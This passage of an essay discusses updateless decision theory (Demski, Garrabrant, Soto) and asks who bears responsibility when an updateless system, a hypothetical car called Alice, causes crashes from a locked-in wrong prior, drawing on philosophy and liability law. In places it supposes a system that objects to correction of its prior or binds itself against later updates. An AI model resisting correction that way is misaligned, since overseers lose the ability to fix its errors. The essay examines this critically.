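cousin_it objects that rainbows everywhere would be the right answer. Demski replies that people know his algorithm is better by their true values, whatever those are. His own figures support this when the alternative is the updateful fallback, or when it is rainbows everywhere and people care only about their own world. The claim fails if people turn out to love rainbows in every world, because the algorithm, which acts as insurance, gives them 100, while rainbows everywhere would give them 200.

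A system that follows *Geometric UDT* is still updateless by some prior. Theorems in decision theory show that if no other policy does better under every hypothesis at once, the policy is optimal for some set of weights on the hypotheses. Demski calls these weights the fair prior and the designers' actual credences the honest prior. On this proposal, a formula produces the beliefs that govern the system, and they belong to none of the candidates. The designers influence them by choosing the fallback and the list of hypotheses.

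### A later self that knows more mathematics

These mechanisms assume that the agent can work out its whole policy at the start. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why that assumption fails for a real system. In the usual models, the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs from the beginning and learns only by observing events in the world. It never becomes more capable, so it can choose a policy at the start that its later selves follow without thinking.

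A real system also learns mathematics as it goes. Suppose it expects to settle ten yes-or-no mathematical questions and then choose between two acts. A policy must assign an act to each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Only one set of answers can be correct, but the early self can't tell which. It therefore has to choose a program for the later self to run, and it can't foresee everything that program will do.

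Garrabrant compares this to the position of people who build a powerful AI. He calls the problem of how a limited agent can get a more capable one to do what it wants robust delegation. The limited agent has control at first because it designs the other, but it may lose control later. Garrabrant argues that an agent can avoid ever conflicting with its later self only if a single center of control governs it at all times. That center must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self must keep using its greater abilities on the center's behalf.

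The early self thus has to trust the later one to use new mathematics to find better acts, but not to back out of old bargains. Suppose an early self that knows a hundred digits of pi leaves the instruction to pay Omega whenever it asks about a digit beyond the hundredth. If Omega instead asks about the number of primes below a trillion, the instruction doesn't cover the case, and the later self has to work out what the early one would have wanted. By then it knows the answer, and by its own credences paying would waste $10. A written list of exceptions is therefore not enough, and the early self needs some reason to expect its successor to extend the list in good faith.

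Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a partial solution. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. An early stage of the inductor chooses how the system will use the results of later stages. The early stage's ignorance is useful because its probabilities can still treat a predictor's forecast as depending on the choice. The robot that found a proof of what Omega had predicted took all the money and got $10, but a stage that hadn't yet found the proof could have chosen to take half. The early stage picks programs more or less blindly, though, and Demski would prefer good policies to have a structure that people can read.

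The designers must also choose how early the stage should be. If the system has done almost no calculation, it may accept foolish bargains, but if it has done a lot, it will already have computed the digits.

### Can any rule separate safe updates from unsafe ones?

Soto denies that any such design can work for every prior. He argues that an agent that learns a digit of pi and acts on it will do better wherever the digit matters directly, but can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. Refusing to act on the digit keeps that ability but gives up the direct benefits. A procedure for deciding which information to use doesn't avoid this tradeoff. If the procedure depends on all the agent's information, including the digit, the agent has already lost the ability to coordinate. If it doesn't, it is another updateless policy, chosen from a prior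 that may be wrong.

All the mechanisms above face this dilemma. At time 0, somebody has to choose the delay in Eventual Learning, the hypotheses and fallback in *Geometric UDT*, and the stage that selects the policy. If the system may revise the delay after it learns how the coin landed, it will cut the delay to zero whenever the coin went against it. If it may not, it is stuck with a badly chosen delay as well.

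One of Soto's commenters proposed a fixed rule that agents update on the results of their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays Omega when the offer depends on a coin flip but refuses when it depends on a digit of pi. The commenter accepted the loss from refusing because he expected such offers to be rare. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and warned that other agents might not respect it and could profit by exploiting those who do. The commenter replied that an agent could bind itself where updating would hurt, but Soto pointed out that it would have to do this before it had thought much about anything.

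The line between observation and argument is also awkward for *P*₁ and *P*₂. A system that discovers which prior people hold by watching what they do has made an observation and must stay updateless about it, but it may update if it reaches the same conclusion by philosophical argument. Designers who want the system to learn which prior people hold probably wouldn't want the method to determine whether it can update.

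In his exchange with Soto, Demski granted that no agent can have all the benefits of both updating and not updating. But he thought an agent could accept Omega's repeated offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and "have some cake and eat some too". Soto answered that this doesn't lessen the conflict, because someone with five cakes can eat some and keep others but still has to choose for each one. Demski saw no disagreement, and added that a randomized policy would even let an agent divide a single cake.

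The table of five offers supports both Soto and Demski. By the original prior, accepting all five is worth $24,750 and accepting two is worth $9,900, so the agent keeps 40% of the gain and loses at most $200 if the coin has gone against it. If Omega instead makes one offer of $50,000 against $500, and pays in proportion to the agent's chance of accepting, then under the same formula the agent accepts with a probability of about 0.495. Soto is right that each offer, or each slice of one, goes wholly to one branch or the other. Demski's formula limits the damage from a wrong prior only because he assumed that the branches would have nothing without an agreement, an assumption that comes from the designers.

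## Who is responsible for errors that are locked in?

Suppose Alice's designers set her prior probability that a driver is crazy at 2%, but 20% of the drivers she meets are crazy. One of them dares, Alice drives on as her policy requires, and the crash injures him badly.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person responsible for a harm. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known about the risk or been at fault for not knowing. Someone whom a crowd pushes into a passer-by fails the first condition. A cook who unknowingly serves nuts to an allergic guest fails the second, unless the guest mentioned the allergy when booking and the cook never checked the booking.

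None of the designers meets both conditions when the cars are about to collide, because they can't stop Alice and may not know that she is on the road. Anyone who wants to blame them has to point to an earlier moment. Similarly, people blame drunk drivers for getting into the car, even if no drunk person could have braked in time. For an updateless system, the relevant moments are time 0 and any later moment when somebody could have switched it off.

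A crash doesn't prove that the prior was wrong. Even if the true share were 0.02, as the designers expected, Alice would hit about 20 drivers in every thousand encounters, and the designers accepted those crashes in advance. If the true share is 0.20, she hits about 200. The designers were mistaken about 180 of those crashes but can't plead ignorance about the 20 they expected, though nobody can say which crashes belong to which group.

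The payoffs the designers chose can also be criticized, because the −10 for a collision counts only the harm to Alice. If they had given the other driver's injuries equal weight, a collision would count as −20, and always daring would be the better policy only when *p* is below 1/20.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the traditional practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behavior, so Matthias thought the manufacturer could not be morally responsible or liable for it. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

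Alice is a poor example of this gap if her prior was written by hand. Her designers can work out before she meets anyone that she will always dare, and she causes harm because she doesn't learn. Matthias's argument applies better to a prior that nobody wrote down, such as one learned from text.

One reply is that control over a policy can be enough for responsibility. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Johannes Himmelreich, 2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Alice's designers have a great deal of control in this sense, since changing 0.02 to 0.12 would have prevented every crash.

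Other philosophers answer that responsibility includes more than blame. A developer may owe an injured person an explanation, owe the public an account of its decisions, and have a duty to prevent further harm. Matthias's argument mostly concerns blame, so these duties could hold even if he is right. A locked-in prior makes it harder to prevent further harm because Alice will object to a correction, but her developer can still take her off the road.

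### Designers who wrote in their own credences

These designers had full control over the number, so their responsibility depends on whether they should have known better. Suppose they watched ten drivers, saw no crazy ones, and settled on 0.02. If the true share is 0.20, a sample of ten will contain no crazy drivers about 11% of the time. They could easily have watched more drivers, so their ignorance is their own fault. If they had watched 50 drivers and seen one crazy one, they would have been very unlucky, since only about one in 5,000 samples of that size contains at most one crazy driver.

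The careful designers' second decision, to fix the chance at 0.02 for every new opponent, is harder to defend because 50 observations don't justify such certainty. If they knew that leaving this chance uncertain in the prior could have let Alice learn from her crashes, and chose the fixed figure because it was simpler, they are to blame for most of those crashes, even if 0.02 was a sensible best guess.

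### A developer who left it to the text

Now suppose the developer took Alice's prior from a language model whose training text produced a credence of 0.08. She always dares, and the same driver gets hurt. Thousands of writers contributed to that figure, but none of them could have known how their stories would affect a car's behavior. A rival who planted stories to shift the figure is different, because he intended the effect. The developer chose which text to include but may never have learned the resulting credence.

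An updateless system needs a prior, and no setting is neutral, so a developer who doesn't set the prior has still chosen where it comes from. The developer is responsible for that choice, just as a driver who closes her eyes at a junction is responsible for closing them, even though she doesn't choose to hit anybody.

The comparison is unfair if the text is a better guide to strangers than the developer's own knowledge. Following a good map instead of memory isn't reckless, even if the map turns out to be wrong. The developer therefore has to show that it had good reason to trust the text on this subject, and that it prompted the model for the figure in several ways before release. If it did both and the figure was still wrong, it has a much better excuse.

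But the developer also chose to make Alice updateless. An updateful Alice would never have hit anyone. By making her updateless, the developer decided that getting other drivers to give way justified some collisions with strangers. The developer has to defend that decision whichever source supplied the credences.

### A system that bound itself

Suppose instead that the developer built an updateful Alice, who then bound herself to always dare because her own credence was 0.05. The developer chose neither that credence nor when she bound herself.

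But it chose to let her make binding commitments, and it could have foreseen how she would use that power. A company that lets a new employee sign contracts is in a similar position. It may not know which contracts he will sign, but it is responsible for the decision to trust him and for how closely it checks his work.

### Designers who built in deference

Other designers might give Alice a starting prior of 0.12, so that she swerves when dared, and let her replace it with the figure she reaches after further study. A faulty data feed then lowers her prior to 0.02, and she starts to dare. The designers didn't control the new number, but they still controlled the procedure that produced it, and they were careless if anyone could write to the feed.

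If the designers had shut out all later evidence, they might have locked in a different mistake. As Soto argues, either choice carries some risk, so a failure of deference alone doesn't show that they did wrong. They are more clearly at fault if they could have reviewed each change to Alice's prior but didn't.

### Could Alice be responsible herself?

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a machine can't be responsible for a war crime because it can't suffer, and so can't be punished. But courts fine companies, which can't suffer either. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses giving some AI systems legal personality, as India has done for temples and New Zealand for a river. This could fill gaps in liability and give the systems a reason to behave safely. But developers could use their systems to shield themselves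 from claims, and a system would need its own money to pay anyone.

The incentive would affect an updateless system only through its prior. Suppose the law fines Alice *F* units for each crash. Always daring is then worth −(10 + *F*)*p*, so if her credence *p* is 0.02, she swerves only if *F* is above 40. A law that takes effect after time 0 can still change her behavior if her prior allowed for such a law and her policy specifies what to do if it passes. If her designers never considered such a law, she ignores the fines.

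Blaming Alice would have even less effect. People usually blame someone partly in the hope that they will see their mistake and act differently, but Alice can agree that 0.02 was a bad figure and still drive on at the next encounter.

### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

Suppose two companies each watch 50 drivers, see one crazy driver, and release the same Alice. The true share of crazy drivers is 0.02 where the first company's customers drive and 0.20 where the second's do. Both companies were equally careful, so it is hard to blame one more than the other, even though the second company's cars cause ten times as many crashes.

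The Law Commission discusses a similar problem in the law of negligence. In its example, a household robot passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover. The robot's makers could argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, but even very small risks can count as foreseeable, and the exact way the harm comes about doesn't have to be. The Law Commission adds that "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers might still escape liability if they took all reasonable precautions.

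Designers of an updateless system know from the start that some entries in its prior are wrong, though not which ones, and that the system won't correct all of them. They can't fairly call such an error a complete surprise, and they can prepare for it by keeping a reliable way to switch the system off and setting money aside for victims. The same is true of a crash between two updateless cars from different companies, since Clifton described this kind of clash in 2020.

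Even if nobody is to blame, the cost falls on the injured driver unless someone compensates them. The driver gained nothing from a policy that made other people give way to Alice. This is a reason for developers to pay even when they have done nothing wrong.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts?

Courts have already had to decide whose state of mind matters when a program acts on instructions written earlier. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. An oversight by Quoine had cut off its own pricing program, and few orders remained on the exchange. B2C2's trading software then used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange was automatically closing two customers' positions and bought ether at that price. Quoine canceled the trades the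 next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the contracts rested on a mistake. But no person knew of the trades when they happened. The majority held that, for programs that always give the same output for the same input, a court should examine what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had added the fallback mainly to keep the software running and protect the company, not to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood.

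Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority refused to let the parties reconsider terms their programs had already accepted, which is close to how an updateless agent treats its own policy. Mance's test, which resembles updating, would better protect a company whose bargaining system made a terrible deal because of a bad prior. But it would also weaken the system's commitments, since opponents would know that a court might not enforce them.

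The cases also differ in purpose. B2C2's programmer chose his price to keep a program running, while Alice's policy is meant to influence how other drivers behave. The court had to decide whether contracts were valid, not who should pay for an injury. Its approach also depends on what the programmer had in mind, and if a prior came from text, there may be nobody who had a particular figure in mind.

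The majority's time frame is still useful for Alice's crash because it covers anyone who learns of a mistake after programming and lets the program run in order to exploit it. Suppose Alice's operators read her log after a hundred encounters and find 20 crashes. The log can't change her policy, but they now know that 0.02 was wrong. If they leave her on the road because other drivers still give way, they can no longer rely on what they believed at time 0.

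### Commitments and defects in current law

For contracts, the clearest recent text is UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the United Nations' trade law commission drafted for countries to adopt if they wish. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. Without such an agreement, they are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. A company that used Alice to bargain would therefore normally answer for her commitments, whoever supplied the beliefs in her prior. Whether it could recover its losses from her developer is a separate question.

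Injuries fall under other rules. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that the lawyers Lavy, Munden and colleagues published for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026, covers harms that nobody intended. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), it finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. That could protect the maker of a language model whose beliefs another company installed in Alice. But her crash is hard to class as unintended, because she drives on knowing that she will hit the other car.

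The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect came from software still under its control or from its failure to provide a safety update.

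Alice's figure of 0.02 was there from the start, so this defense would not help her manufacturer. The defense matters more for a system that revises its own prior after release. A manufacturer that had given up any means of altering the system might argue that a bad revision was outside its control. If courts accepted that argument, manufacturers would have a reason to build systems that nobody can correct.
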